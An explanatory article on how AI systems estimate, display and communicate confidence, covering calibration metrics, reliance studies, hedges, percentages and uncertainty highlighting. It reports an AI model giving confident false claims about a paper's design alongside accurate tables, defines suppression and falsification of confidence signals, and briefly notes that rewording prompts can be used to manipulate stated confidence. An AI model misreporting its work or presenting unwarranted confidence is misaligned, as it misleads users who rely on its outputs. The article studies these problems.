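# Communicating the uncertainty of AI outputs, and how uncertainty signals can be suppressed

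## Confidence, calibration and reliance

A confidence signal is anything an AI system shows its user that indicates how likely an output is to be correct. It can be a percentage, a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but", a highlighted phrase, a warning, or a prediction set, which is a list of possible answers built to contain the true one a chosen percentage of the time. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, produce false statements as fluently as true ones, so the prose alone does little to help a reader tell them apart. Researchers use statistics to check whether a confidence signal is accurate, and the psychology of judgement to study how people respond to it.

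*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a small incident from September 2026, when Sánchez was drafting the paper with help from Claude Fable 5, a model made by Anthropic. The model produced accurate tables from his result files and, in the same exchange, made three false claims about the paper's design. One was that the paper had no test requiring long chains of look-ups, when it did. The model's tone did not distinguish the false claims from the accurate tables. Sánchez caught them because the model's account of the experiment was inconsistent and he went back to the source documents.

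Now imagine the same false sentence with a few words added: "low confidence, design file not opened". That addition is an uncertainty flag, a confidence signal that warns the user that a particular output may be wrong. The sentence is as false as before, but the reader now has a reason to check it before anything else, and knows which file to open. (Sánchez reports a single observation and estimates no error rate from it.)

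### From estimate to decision

An uncertainty signal has to pass through four stages. First, the AI system or a tool alongside it estimates how likely a claim is to be true. That estimate is then expressed as a number, a phrase or a colour. Next, the interface may or may not display the signal where the user will see it. Finally, the user decides whether to accept the output, check it or reject it.

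The confidence signal can fail at any of these points. A system can present a 60% estimate as an unqualified sentence, a designer can put the percentage in a menu that nobody opens, and a user in a hurry can skip a clearly visible warning. Suppression means removing, hiding or weakening a confidence signal before it reaches the person who decides. Falsification means making the signal show a level of confidence that the system's reliability does not justify. No flag reached Sánchez, and the exchange alone does not show whether the system lacked a usable estimate or had one that never appeared in the text.

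Software sometimes makes part of the decision to rely on an AI output. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, study a gate that acts on every answer whose score exceeds a threshold and sends the rest to a human reviewer. Expressing and displaying uncertainty then amounts to passing a number between programs, and the quality of the gate's decisions depends almost entirely on how good the confidence estimate is.

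### Four ways to estimate confidence

A language model generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each candidate token given the text so far. Alves and Vermeersch point out that none of these figures is the probability that the finished answer is correct. Developers have to estimate that from something else.

Token probabilities are the confidence signal that takes the least extra computation to obtain. A common method averages the log probabilities of the generated tokens. This measures how likely the wording was, which is related to whether the answer is true but not the same. A popular misconception can score high, and a correct answer can score low because its probability is split among several natural phrasings. In Alves and Vermeersch's tests, the average separated right from wrong answers far better when they computed it over only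 the answer itself, leaving out the surrounding formatting and explanation. Many commercial services do not return token probabilities, and ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *ConfidenceBench* that training on human feedback can distort them.

Measuring agreement among repeated samples needs no such access. The developer asks the model the same question several times with some randomness, groups the answers that mean the same thing, and calculates the share in the largest group. If nine samples out of ten name the same city, the agreement is 90%. This measures how stable the answer is, but it fails when the model has learned an error so thoroughly that every sample repeats it. Alves and Vermeersch left the method out of their comparison because it takes a lot of computation, which grows with the number of samples.

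A third option is to ask the model for its stated confidence, which it expresses in its own text as a number or in words. Obadinma and Zhu (2025), in *On the Robustness of Verbal Confidence of LLMs in Adversarial Attacks*, define the numerical kind as a score derived strictly from the output words, with no knowledge of the model's internal state. It is therefore available for any model, and it is the kind a chatbot user normally sees. The prompt can request an answer and a percentage straight away, reasoning first and then a percentage, or a separate percentage for every step. In Obadinma and Zhu's work, the step-by-step method gave much lower figures. Rewording a question while keeping its meaning can also change the number, and attackers can exploit this.

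ffrench-Constant and colleagues caution that a model's stated confidence may partly reflect how the model follows instructions or how the prompt frames the request. In small models, stated confidence can give almost no information about whether an answer is correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that models with three to nine billion parameters report near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. It also finds that a measure computed from token probabilities in a single pass is much better at distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones.

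The remaining approach is a separately trained predictor. A developer collects many answers from the model, grades each one as right or wrong, and fits a second, usually much smaller, model to predict the grade. Alves and Vermeersch's version reads the 2,304 numbers in the language model's final layer at the last token of the answer. It standardises them into a vector *z*, weights and sums them, and squeezes the result into a probability:

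$$\hat p = \sigma(w^{\top} z + b)$$

Here *w* holds the learned weights, *b* is a learned constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The whole predictor has 2,305 parameters. For closed models, whose inner layers outsiders cannot read, the same paper trains predictors only on the text of the passage, question and answer. A trained predictor measures how closely a new answer resembles past successes and failures, so it needs a large stock of graded answers and is weakest when the questions differ from those it was trained on.

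### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A low estimate can have different causes that call for different responses. The test by ffrench-Constant and colleagues includes "unknowable" questions, such as what colour a particular street kiosk in Madrid was on 1 April 2026. This question is clear and has one true answer, but the model lacks information that a photograph would supply.

No extra fact about the world will settle an ambiguous question. "When did the war start?" has a correct answer for each war the user might have in mind. A model could have learned all of these dates and still give different answers on different runs, so the low agreement among samples would look the same as if it had not learned them. The useful response is to ask which war the user means. ffrench-Constant and colleagues cite earlier work which found that uncertainty estimates can degrade on questions with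 several valid answers.

Ambiguous wording also causes problems for experts. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) gave a model 100 open problems in geometry and later had to discard five because of their wording. In two of the five, the wording omitted a condition, and the model's answer was correct for the problem as written but useless for the one the mathematicians had meant. High confidence in such an answer can be entirely justified and still mislead, because it applies only to the question as written.

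Chance also creates uncertainty. Nobody can predict the exact age at which a stranger will die, however good the life tables are, so the best available answer is a probability.

### Calibration and discrimination

The usefulness of a confidence signal depends on its calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. For example, about 80% of the answers marked 80% should be correct. Discrimination is how well confidence separates correct answers from wrong ones. It is usually measured by the AUROC, the area under a curve that plots hits against false alarms. The AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as one half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a score of 1 means perfect separation.

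For calibration the standard summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving each bin a weight equal to its share of the answers:

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{b}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b-\mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) depends somewhat on where the evaluator draws the bins. One variant is the root-mean-square error that Scale AI calculates from models' stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 difficult questions. ECE also discards the direction of the error. Subtracting accuracy from average confidence recovers it, since a positive result indicates overconfidence and a negative one underconfidence.

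The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between the confidence *p* attached to an answer and the outcome *y*, which is 1 if the answer was correct and 0 if it was wrong:

$$\mathrm{Brier}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}(p_i-y_i)^2$$

A lower score is better. On average, a forecaster scores best by reporting the probability it really holds rather than exaggerating.

Suppose two systems answer the same 1,000 questions and each gets 800 right. System A reports 80% confidence in every answer. System B reports 95% confidence in 600 answers, of which 570 are correct, and 57.5% in the other 400, of which 230 are correct. Each system's accuracy equals its confidence at every level it uses, so both are perfectly calibrated and have an ECE of zero.

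System A has a Brier score of 0.16, and System B has a score of about 0.126. Each of System A's 800 correct answers contributes (0.80 − 1)² = 0.04 and each of its 200 wrong answers contributes 0.80² = 0.64, for a total of 160 over 1,000 answers. System B's 600 high-confidence answers contribute 28.5 and its other 400 contribute 97.75, for a total of 126.25. The AUROC is 0.5 for System A and about 0.78 for System B.

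The difference is larger for the user than it looks from those decimals. Someone with time to check 400 answers can check B's 400 doubtful ones and find 170 of the 200 errors. A gives no indication of which answers to check, so checking 400 at random would find only about 80 errors.

In a standard decomposition, the Brier score equals the calibration error, minus the resolution (a measure of how far accuracy in each group departs from overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on overall accuracy. Both systems have zero calibration error, and the last term is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 for both. System B's advantage therefore comes entirely from its resolution, which is 0.6 × 0.15² + 0.4 × 0.225², or about 0.034, compared with zero for System A.

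Systems similar to System A exist in practice. Alves and Vermeersch tested several estimators on 10,705 answers from one small model, 81% of which were correct, and found that ranking the estimators by calibration gave nearly the opposite order to ranking them by discrimination. The last column of the table shows the share of answers that a gate could release without review while keeping 95% of the released answers correct.

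| Way of estimating | ECE | AUROC | Released at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor trained on the model's final layer | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |
| Predictors trained on text only | 0.23–0.30 | 0.80 | 9.0–22.7% |
| Average token log-probability | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Separate call asking the model to judge the answer | 0.07 | 0.72 | 0.5% |
| Stated confidence | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0.0% |

Stated confidence ties for the lowest calibration error in the table but is useless for the gate, because it took only eight distinct values over the whole set, most of them near the overall accuracy. The trained predictor has a high calibration error because its scores are too low, but a standard rescaling, which stretches the scores without changing their order, cut its ECE from 0.22 to 0.006. Because such rescaling preserves the order, it can't improve discrimination. An estimate that ranks answers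 well but is poorly calibrated is therefore a better starting point than one that is well calibrated but ranks them poorly.

The study tested only one model, with two billion parameters, and about 98% of the answers come from a test in which the answer sits in a supplied passage. On the few questions of another type, the methods' error ranges overlapped too much to rank them. On six question sets the trained predictor had not seen, the share of answers it could release at 95% accuracy fell from 62.1% to 20.7%, though no other method exceeded 0.4% on those sets. A much larger model's stated confidence may well be more informative than this one's.

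### How well calibrated current models are

In August 2026, Khaitan and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra, an OpenAI model, greatly overestimated its ability to settle open conjectures in geometric analysis. They had it list 100 conjectures that it rated itself at least 50% likely to settle, with a probability for each, and then attempt them all. An audit removed problems that were already solved or badly posed, leaving 87. The model's average stated probability was 61.7%, but it solved only nine problems (10.3%). Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.513, and its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every problem.

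These figures probably overstate the trouble ordinary users face. The model was forecasting whether it would solve a research problem, which is a different task from rating an answer it has already given. It also picked the problems itself, and picking those with the highest forecasts tends to favor overestimates. The list included no forecasts below 50%, so the study has no data on low confidence.

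The gap between confidence and accuracy is smaller on easier work, and it varies between models. Sánchez tested six models on 41 questions about a set of invented financial documents, running each question three times. When he supplied only the relevant documents, GPT-5.6 Sol gave all 123 of its answers a confidence between 90 and 100, with a mean of 98.5, but 82.9% were correct. Like System A, it expressed nearly constant confidence, and the level was too high. Fable 5 gave 97 of its answers a confidence in the same range, with a mean of 94.5, and 94.8% of them were correct. When he mixed the evidence with irrelevant files, Fable 5 was mildly overconfident, with a mean confidence of 93.5 in that range and 88.9% of those answers correct. The study is small and has one author, and his later audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong, which would exaggerate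 overconfidence in every model.

Older tests cover more models. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions to 15 models. Claude Opus 4.6 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview shared the best Brier score, 0.103. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105. Five models scored worse than 0.1875, the score for guessing at random and stating 25% confidence each time. The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so part of the leaders' advantage comes from getting more questions right. A test on formal proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), reports average calibration errors of 0.12 to 0.13 for GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 and describes only those three as respectable.

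Difficulty accounts for much of this spread. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave six question sets to 11 models, all from 2025 or earlier, under a preregistered analysis plan. Average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%. Overconfidence was concentrated in the hard sets, and most models were underconfident on the easy ones. To vary only difficulty, they asked the models to guess a person's age at death from sex and current age, and to state the probability that the guess would fall within a given number of years. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true probability, from US life tables, was 9.6%.

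People show the same pattern. The simplest explanation Michael and colleagues offer is that confidence tracks difficulty only loosely, which doesn't require anyone to be vain. Accuracy changes more than confidence as questions get harder or easier, so people end up overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. If this is right, a single calibration figure for a model is of little use to a user unless the test questions were about as hard as the user's own. An open conjecture is among the hardest questions a user could ask.

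Models' stated confidence has been better at ranking their answers than at predicting how often they are right. In Khaitan and colleagues' study the AUROC was 0.714, and four of the 17 problems rated 75% or higher were solved, compared with five of the other 70. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could name the writers of unsigned texts. When Claude Fable 5.2 stated a confidence of 25% or more, it named the right person 87% of the time, well above its overall rate on most of the study's collections. This result may not generalise, because GPT-5.6 Sol put every answer on Sánchez's documents in the top confidence band, which left almost nothing to rank. For now, a leading model's percentages are best read as a rough ranking of its answers within one kind of task, and their literal values need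 testing on questions like the user's own.

### Appropriate reliance, overreliance and underreliance

At the decision stage, evaluation shifts from the system to the person. Appropriate reliance means accepting the AI's correct outputs and rejecting its wrong ones. Overreliance is accepting wrong outputs, and underreliance is rejecting correct ones. The same person can do both. A user who accepts everything from System B accepts 200 wrong answers, which is overreliance. A user who rejects every answer marked 57.5% avoids 170 of those errors but underrelies on the system by also rejecting 230 correct answers.

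Users can get out of that bind by checking answers, and how much checking is worthwhile depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a check counts as a loss of one unit and always finds and fixes a mistake, while a missed error counts as a loss of *L* units. Checking an answer with confidence *p* is then worthwhile when (1 − *p*) × *L* is greater than 1. If *L* is 4, System A's uniform 80% confidence makes checking seem not worthwhile, so its user misses 200 errors and loses 800 units. System B's user checks the 400 doubtful answers and misses 30 errors, losing 520 units. If *L* is 10, A's user has to check all 1,000 answers, losing 1,000 units, while B's user still checks only 400 and loses 700. Alves and Vermeersch similarly argue that a wrong entry in a patient record justifies a strict threshold but a mislabelled support ticket does not. In their tests, the trained predictor, set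 for 95% accuracy, focused reviewers' time on answers that were more likely to be wrong, with errors in 43% of the review queue compared with 19% of answers overall.

The arithmetic assumes that a person sees the 57.5%, takes it to mean 57.5% and acts on it. But according to Dreslin and Baweja (2025), earlier work leaves it unclear how analysts in high-stakes settings engage with uncertainty information from AI models, or how far it changes their trust and reliance. Their paper, *Yes, No, Maybe So*, is a research plan from the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory in the United States. They proposed to begin by showing analysts several outputs with uncertainty information and asking what they made of it.

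## What readers take words, percentages and labels to mean

### When no confidence signal appears

A reader who sees no confidence signal still forms an impression of how sure the system is. People judge one another's confidence from tone of voice, hesitation and the speed of a reply, and they carry the habit over to machines. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven preregistered experiments in which participants watched another agent make a series of choices and rated, from 0 to 100, how confident it seemed in each one. In the first three experiments, the agent chose which of two patches of visual noise hid a faint striped pattern. The agent appeared as another person in some blocks and as a robot or computer algorithm in others. The same formulas generated its behaviour in both cases, so the human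 and the machine performed equally well and equally fast.

Participants still rated the machine as more confident. The difference held when both agents behaved like earlier human volunteers and when both behaved like a neural network, answering in about a quarter of a second. It also held for a general knowledge quiz, but it shrank when the task was to categorise emotions, which is more a matter of opinion. In the last experiment, Colombatto and Fleming manipulated what participants believed about each agent's ability and found that these beliefs caused the difference in ratings.

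The ratings also varied from choice to choice. According to Ракурс's *Люди переоцінюють надійність відповідей штучного інтелекту*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, people inferred more confidence from fast answers and easy decisions. They also attributed more confidence to agents they considered capable, even when they had no good grounds for considering them so. Each experiment had 52 to 113 participants after exclusions, and the agents in the visual task did not write prose as a chatbot does, so the size of the effect in ordinary use is uncertain.

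With chatbots, a fast reply can also count against the answer. Washington Square News (2026), a New York University student newspaper, reports an experiment in which people received the same chatbot answers after two, nine or 20 seconds. Those who waited two seconds were more likely to find the answers less thoughtful, and those who waited longer tended to rate them more favourably. NYU Tandon's *Why Faster AI Isn’t Always Better* adds that brief delays made answers seem more useful. The two findings are compatible, since someone who replies instantly can seem both sure and careless. In neither case did the timing tell people whether the answer was right. (A chatbot's delay can simply reflect a busy server.)

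Longer explanations raised readers' confidence in a language model's answers even when the extra length did not improve accuracy, according to experiments by Mark Steyvers and colleagues described in UC Irvine (2025). The researchers gave 301 people in the United States sets of 40 test questions with the model's answers, and participants consistently overestimated how likely each answer was to be correct. Steyvers calls the mismatch between a model's actual knowledge and what people think it knows the calibration gap. A second mismatch, the discrimination gap, is the difference between how well the model and its readers can distinguish its correct answers from its wrong ones.

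When an answer's hedge is removed, readers still estimate how likely the answer is to be correct, using whatever else is on the screen. In Steyvers's experiments, their estimates were too high.

### What a hedge changes

Steyvers and colleagues also had answers open with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", depending on the model's internal confidence. Readers' confidence rose with each stronger phrase, and they report that both gaps narrowed. The wording helped because it carried information about which answers were likely to be wrong.

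*I'm Not Sure, But* (Kim, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of hedges that carried no information about whether an answer was right. In September 2023, 404 online workers each answered eight yes-or-no medical questions, using any resources they liked. One group had no AI. The other three also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four of the eight questions. One of these groups saw plain answers. The other two saw hedges on a randomly chosen half of the answers, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but it seems...") or impersonally ("It's not clear, but it seems...").

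| Group | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly | Confidence in the AI's answer (1–5) | Willingness to use the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 80.9% | 63.9% | 3.95 | 3.25 |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% | 3.66 | 2.91 |
| Impersonal hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% | 3.80 | 3.36 |
| No AI | 58.4% | 74.2% | – | – |

Compared with plain answers, first-person hedges had a significant effect on all four measures. Impersonal hedges moved agreement, accuracy and confidence in the same direction, but by less, and had no significant effect on any measure. An exploratory analysis suggested that the first-person group did better because it accepted fewer wrong answers, though it still accepted some. Participants' beliefs about the system's ability and honesty hardly differed between the groups.

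The evidence is too weak to conclude that a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure") works and an impersonal one ("It's not clear") doesn't. When Kim and colleagues compared the two hedged groups directly, the only significant difference was in willingness to use the system. Agreement fell more from unhedged to hedged answers in the impersonal group (84.7% to 70.9%) than in the first-person group (79.5% to 73.4%). An impersonal hedge may make people doubt the answer it accompanies, while repeated first-person hedges may make them doubt the system as a whole. One participant in the first-person group called the system "very non-committal" and gave that as a reason for not trusting it.

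Accuracy improved even though hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than unhedged ones. This was probably because the system was wrong half the time, so anything that led people to look elsewhere helped. Participants in the first-person group reported using their own internet searches for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. The group without AI, which relied on its own searches for 93% of its answers, scored highest. If the system had been right 95% of the time, the same random hedges would mostly have cast doubt on correct answers.

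Within each hedged group, accuracy was about the same on hedged and unhedged answers. This may be why *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) describes the study as finding no gain in accuracy. However, the comparison between groups showed a gain for first-person hedges.

### What "85% confident" means

Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, found that people disagree about what a percentage measures, even though it looks harder to misread than a phrase. In March 2025 the team interviewed eight Americans aged 16 to 29 who used AI at least weekly. They saw mock-ups of a chatbot answering a question about a medicine's side effects. The mock-ups showed the chatbot's confidence as a label (high or low), as a percentage (85% or 30%), or in phrases such as "reliable sources agree".

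They gave "confidence" at least four meanings. The table applies each to an imaginary answer with 20 separate statements and an 85% confidence rating.

| What the reader takes confidence to be | What 85% then implies | What the reader would sensibly do |
|---|---|---|
| The chance that the answer is correct | About 15 in 100 answers with this rating are wrong | Check if an error would be costly |
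| The share of the answer that is accurate | Three of the 20 statements are wrong | Look for the three |
| The share of the answer that comes from the cited source | 17 statements come from the source, which may itself be wrong | Judge the source |
| A sign that the system has already checked | The work is done | Nothing |

The most dangerous way to read high confidence is as a sign that the system has checked its answer. One interviewee described her reaction to it this way: "okay, you double-checked, you verified. So I wouldn't need to do that". None of the common ways of estimating confidence, from token probabilities to a separately trained predictor, requires the system to look anything up. If missing an error is ten times as bad as having to check, an answer with an 85% chance of being correct is still worth checking, but a reader who believes the system has verified it will skip the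 check.

Several interviewees switched between meanings during a single interview. Interviews with eight young people can't show how common each meaning is, but if one person holds two of them within an hour, a designer can't assume that a bare percentage will communicate the intended one. The interviewees wanted to know how the system had arrived at its score, and one suggested putting the less certain parts of an answer in bold.

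Warren and colleagues then surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. Of these, 79% said it was important to know when a chatbot was not confident about health or medical advice, compared with 42% for role-playing and games. In the previous 30 days, 81% had received at least one inaccurate answer. Yet asking the chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the two least common ways of checking an answer, far less common than searching online or reading the sources the chatbot provided. People may want a chatbot to indicate uncertainty unprompted but not think to ask about it. Another explanation, suggested by the interviews, is that people see a rating as a reason to inspect the evidence and would rather have the evidence itself. However, interviewees said they skipped sources when in a hurry, and some had followed links to pages that did not exist.

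### Labels, percentages and sources side by side

In June 2025, Warren and colleagues compared the formats in an experiment with 5,151 American adults. Each participant saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about caring for a snake plant, the acceleration of a pushed block, or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Some saw a correct answer and others a wrong one. The wrong labetalol answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg, five times the correct one. The screenshot showed one of the following:

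- no indicator
- a small label reading high or low confidence
- the same label in a more prominent bubble
- a percentage, either 85% or 30%
- icons of the sources
- source icons with a sentence expressing high or low confidence

The level of confidence shown made little difference to how accurate participants thought the answers were. On a scale from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate), they rated answers with a high-confidence signal 3.77 on average and answers with a low-confidence signal 3.62. Even the low-confidence average was above the midpoint of 3, whereas someone who took 30% to be the chance of a correct answer should have rated the answer well below 3. The effect of the confidence level did not differ significantly between formats, so the experiment provides no evidence that people took the number more literally than the words.

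Participants trusted the chatbot slightly more with a small label or source icons than with a percentage. No format differed significantly in trust from showing nothing. Source icons with a confidence sentence scored highest on whether the chatbot gave enough information to judge the answer, at 3.50, but this was significantly higher only than the score for the bubble, 3.34.

These averages don't show which format is best, because a good confidence signal raises trust in correct answers and lowers it in wrong ones. No format could do that here, since high and low confidence appeared on correct and wrong answers alike. Readers may have trusted the small label more than the percentage simply because the label looked friendlier.

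When participants then learned whether the answer was correct, the differences between formats disappeared, as one would expect, since a label adds no useful information once the reader knows that the answer is wrong. Correctness had by far the largest effect, with trust in correct and wrong answers differing by nearly two standard deviations. Outside an experiment, people often act before they find out whether an answer is correct, so their first impression still matters.

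Trust fell further on average among people who had seen high confidence (0.57 points) than among those who had seen low confidence (0.41 points). Warren and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer cautious signals, and an interviewee who imagined a confident wrong answer said they would probably stop using AI altogether. However, trust may have fallen further in the high-confidence group partly because it started higher, and a signal that is deliberately too low is also miscalibrated and leads readers to make needless checks. They also suggest that confidence signals had less effect on the medical question, but this remains a conjecture because their reported tests showed no significant interaction between topic and confidence level.

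The experiment probably understates how much a signal can affect readers. Its participants made no decision, and each saw only one answer, so they had nothing to compare "high" or "low" with. In the study by Kim and colleagues, participants had to commit to an answer, and they saw both hedged and unhedged replies from the same system. Their confidence in the AI's answer was 0.44 points lower, again on a five-point scale, when the reply was hedged in the first person.

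### Choosing between numbers, words and labels

A reader of a confidence signal has to work out what the signal refers to and how likely that is. A percentage specifies only the likelihood. "Fairly confident" specifies neither, and a "high" or "low" label only sorts answers into two groups at a cut-off the reader can't see.

The evidence is mixed on whether words or numbers are easier to read. Kim and colleagues cite earlier research in which people often preferred words and found them more intuitive, while even experts misread numbers and charts. But most of Warren and colleagues' interviewees preferred percentages, which they considered more exact, especially for health. The findings may differ because these interviewees were comparing a number with a one-word label. Some thought a label was enough for a simple question with a clear answer.

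Readers interpret words less consistently than percentages. Warren and colleagues cite studies in which people differed widely over what "very confident" meant, and some official bodies therefore publish a probability range for each phrase. Percentages avoid this problem, but readers still disagree about what the percentage refers to.

A percentage can also seem more precise than the system is. Readers may take a figure such as 85% literally, though current models' percentages are better treated as a rough ranking. If a system can reliably sort its answers into only two or three groups, it would be more honest to use a label with a measured rate attached: "High confidence: in our tests, 95 of 100 answers with this label were correct." Readers can take in the label at a glance, and the sentence gives both the number and what it counts. Warren and colleagues recommend explaining what a score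 represents, but did not test such an explanation in their experiment.

### A hedge or a clarifying question

Better wording does not help much when the uncertainty is about what the user is asking. If the system answers "When did the war start?" with "I'm not sure, but 1914", the user will probably check the date, find it is right for the First World War, and never learn that the uncertainty was about which war they meant.

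Poelitz and colleagues studied this kind of ambiguity with a puzzle. A person who could see a target pattern told an AI which of 24 similar-looking pieces to place, without seeing the AI's board. As instructions became vaguer, the AI models made more errors, and their uncertainty, which the researchers asked for separately, also rose. Even so, the models seldom asked for clarification. On instructions with images, GPT-4.1 asked 3.5% of the time, GPT-5.5 6.2% and GPT-5 16.7%. Adding look-alike pieces raised the error rate from 19% to 50% but barely changed the models' uncertainty, so it did not signal a need for clarification. The models tended to choose one wrong piece with almost as much confidence as they had given the right one.

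The researchers then showed 210 people recorded moves by GPT-4.1 and asked what they would do next. Each person saw one version of the AI's messages.

| What the person saw | Accepted correct moves | Accepted wrong moves |
|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% |
| Message plus a precise description of the piece | 78.6% | 57.1% |
| Description, plus hedges only on wrong moves | 73.7% | 36.4% |
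| Description, plus hedges where the model was uncertain | 60.1% | 50.2% |

With the original messages, people could not tell correct moves from wrong ones. The best results in the table came from hedges that no real system could produce, because the researchers used the correct answers to place them. When the researchers placed the hedges using the model's own uncertainty, correct moves were often hedged, and people rejected more of them. People then told correct moves from wrong ones no better than with the description alone.

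Much of the effect came from the description itself, which let people compare the AI's choice with what they had meant, even though it expressed no doubt. Similarly, if a model answers the war question with "The First World War began in 1914", a user who meant another war can notice the mismatch at once. This takes no extra exchange and works even when the model has not detected the ambiguity.

*Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) measured a side effect of clarifying questions in a study of 180 people. Participants used an assistant to make everyday decisions with stated requirements, such as choosing an apartment or a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone then received three responses, two of which broke a requirement. In one case, the assistant recommended a lock that the user could install without help, as they wanted, but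 that would take two weeks to arrive when the deadline was one week.

People who had answered questions felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time reviewing the response, 55 seconds on average compared with 81. Acceptance of correct responses rose from 61% to 76%, and acceptance of responses with an error rose from 39% to 52%. The gap between the two was 22 percentage points without questions and 24 with them, so people had become more accepting of both kinds of response and hardly any better at telling them apart. Some of the extra acceptance was reasonable, because without questions the assistant picked between the user's possible preferences at random, which gave those users more cause to ask for changes. That does not explain why people who had answered questions accepted more responses that broke a stated requirement.

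Neither study compared a clarifying question with a hedge. When the request is ambiguous, a question still seems better, because the assistant gets the missing information instead of leaving the user to guess what is missing. But the user's reply resolves only that ambiguity, and the answer that follows can be wrong for other reasons. In Zheng and colleagues' experiment, people accepted 60% of responses whose error concerned a topic the assistant had asked about, and 43% of those whose error concerned something else. An assistant that has asked how the user wants to install a lock therefore still needs to flag any doubt about whether the lock will arrive in time.

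## Highlighting the uncertain parts of an answer

A percentage or an opening hedge usually applies to a whole answer, but even a short answer can contain dozens of facts. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed readers chatbot biographies of about 150 words, which contained 34 separate facts on average, 43% of them wrong. A reader who learns that such a text is 57% accurate still has to find the errors. Highlighting marks the uncertain words, so the reader knows where to look first.

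### How a score becomes a highlight

A developer first divides the answer into units. The table shows this division for an example sentence from Do and Geyer, "He studied architecture before moving to Paris in 1950".

| Unit | What receives its own score | A possible source of the score |
|---|---|---|
| Token or word | Each of the nine words | The probability the model gave the word |
| Phrase | "before moving to Paris" | Comparison with a source text |
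| Claim | "He moved to Paris", "The move was in 1950" | A fact-check of each claim |
| Relation | "He studied architecture", as support for "He could have designed the house" | The model's stated confidence in each step of the argument |

Each unit then needs a score. A display that colours whole words has to combine the probabilities of their tokens. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, average the log probabilities of a word's *n* tokens and turn the result into an uncertainty score:

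$$u = 1-\exp\Bigl(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p_i\Bigr)$$

Averaging over the tokens in a word dilutes a single low probability. If the uncertainty score is one minus the geometric mean of the token probabilities, a word made of three tokens with probabilities 0.4, 0.9 and 0.9 scores about 0.31, while the first token alone would score 0.6. Scoring larger units can instead flag too much text. In *Highlight All the Phrases*, Do, Ostrand and colleagues (2025) gave a whole phrase a low factuality score if one term in it was wrong, so the colour covered more text than the error did.

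The threshold determines which units get marked. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024) coloured tokens dark red if their log probability was below −1 (a probability of about 37%) and pink if it was below −0.5 (about 61%). They chose these cut-offs to avoid overwhelming the reader and did not base them on measured error rates. Another team, working on computer code, set its cut-off at 69.4%. A token with a probability of 65% would be marked in the second display but not in the first.

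Finally, the designer chooses how the highlighting looks. Villavicencio and colleagues used darker red for more uncertain words and let readers adjust the threshold. Do and colleagues tried colouring the entire answer on a scale from red to green, and marking only the parts with low scores. Marking only low scores leaves a cleaner page, but readers have to guess what unmarked text means.

### Improbable words and false claims

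Suppose the man in the example did study architecture but moved to Rome. After "He", the model could have continued with "studied", "trained" or several other verbs, so "studied" might get a probability of only 30%. "Paris" might get 95%, because so many biographies in the training data mention it. (These figures are invented.) With Bo and colleagues' thresholds, the display would mark "studied" in dark red and leave "Paris" plain. The reader would then check "studied", which is true, and overlook the error in "Paris".

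The same thing happens in code, where a programmer can give a new variable almost any name. In *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023), Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues compared highlights on improbable tokens with highlights on tokens that a programmer was likely to change. To find the second kind, they had nine programmers correct code written by OpenAI's Codex model, with six per task, and highlighted every token that at least four of the six had edited. They set the probability threshold so that both methods highlighted about the same amount of text, 203 and 205 characters over three tasks.

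Thirty other programmers then completed the three tasks, each with a different display.

| | No highlights | Improbable tokens | Tokens likely to be edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task (limit 10) | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

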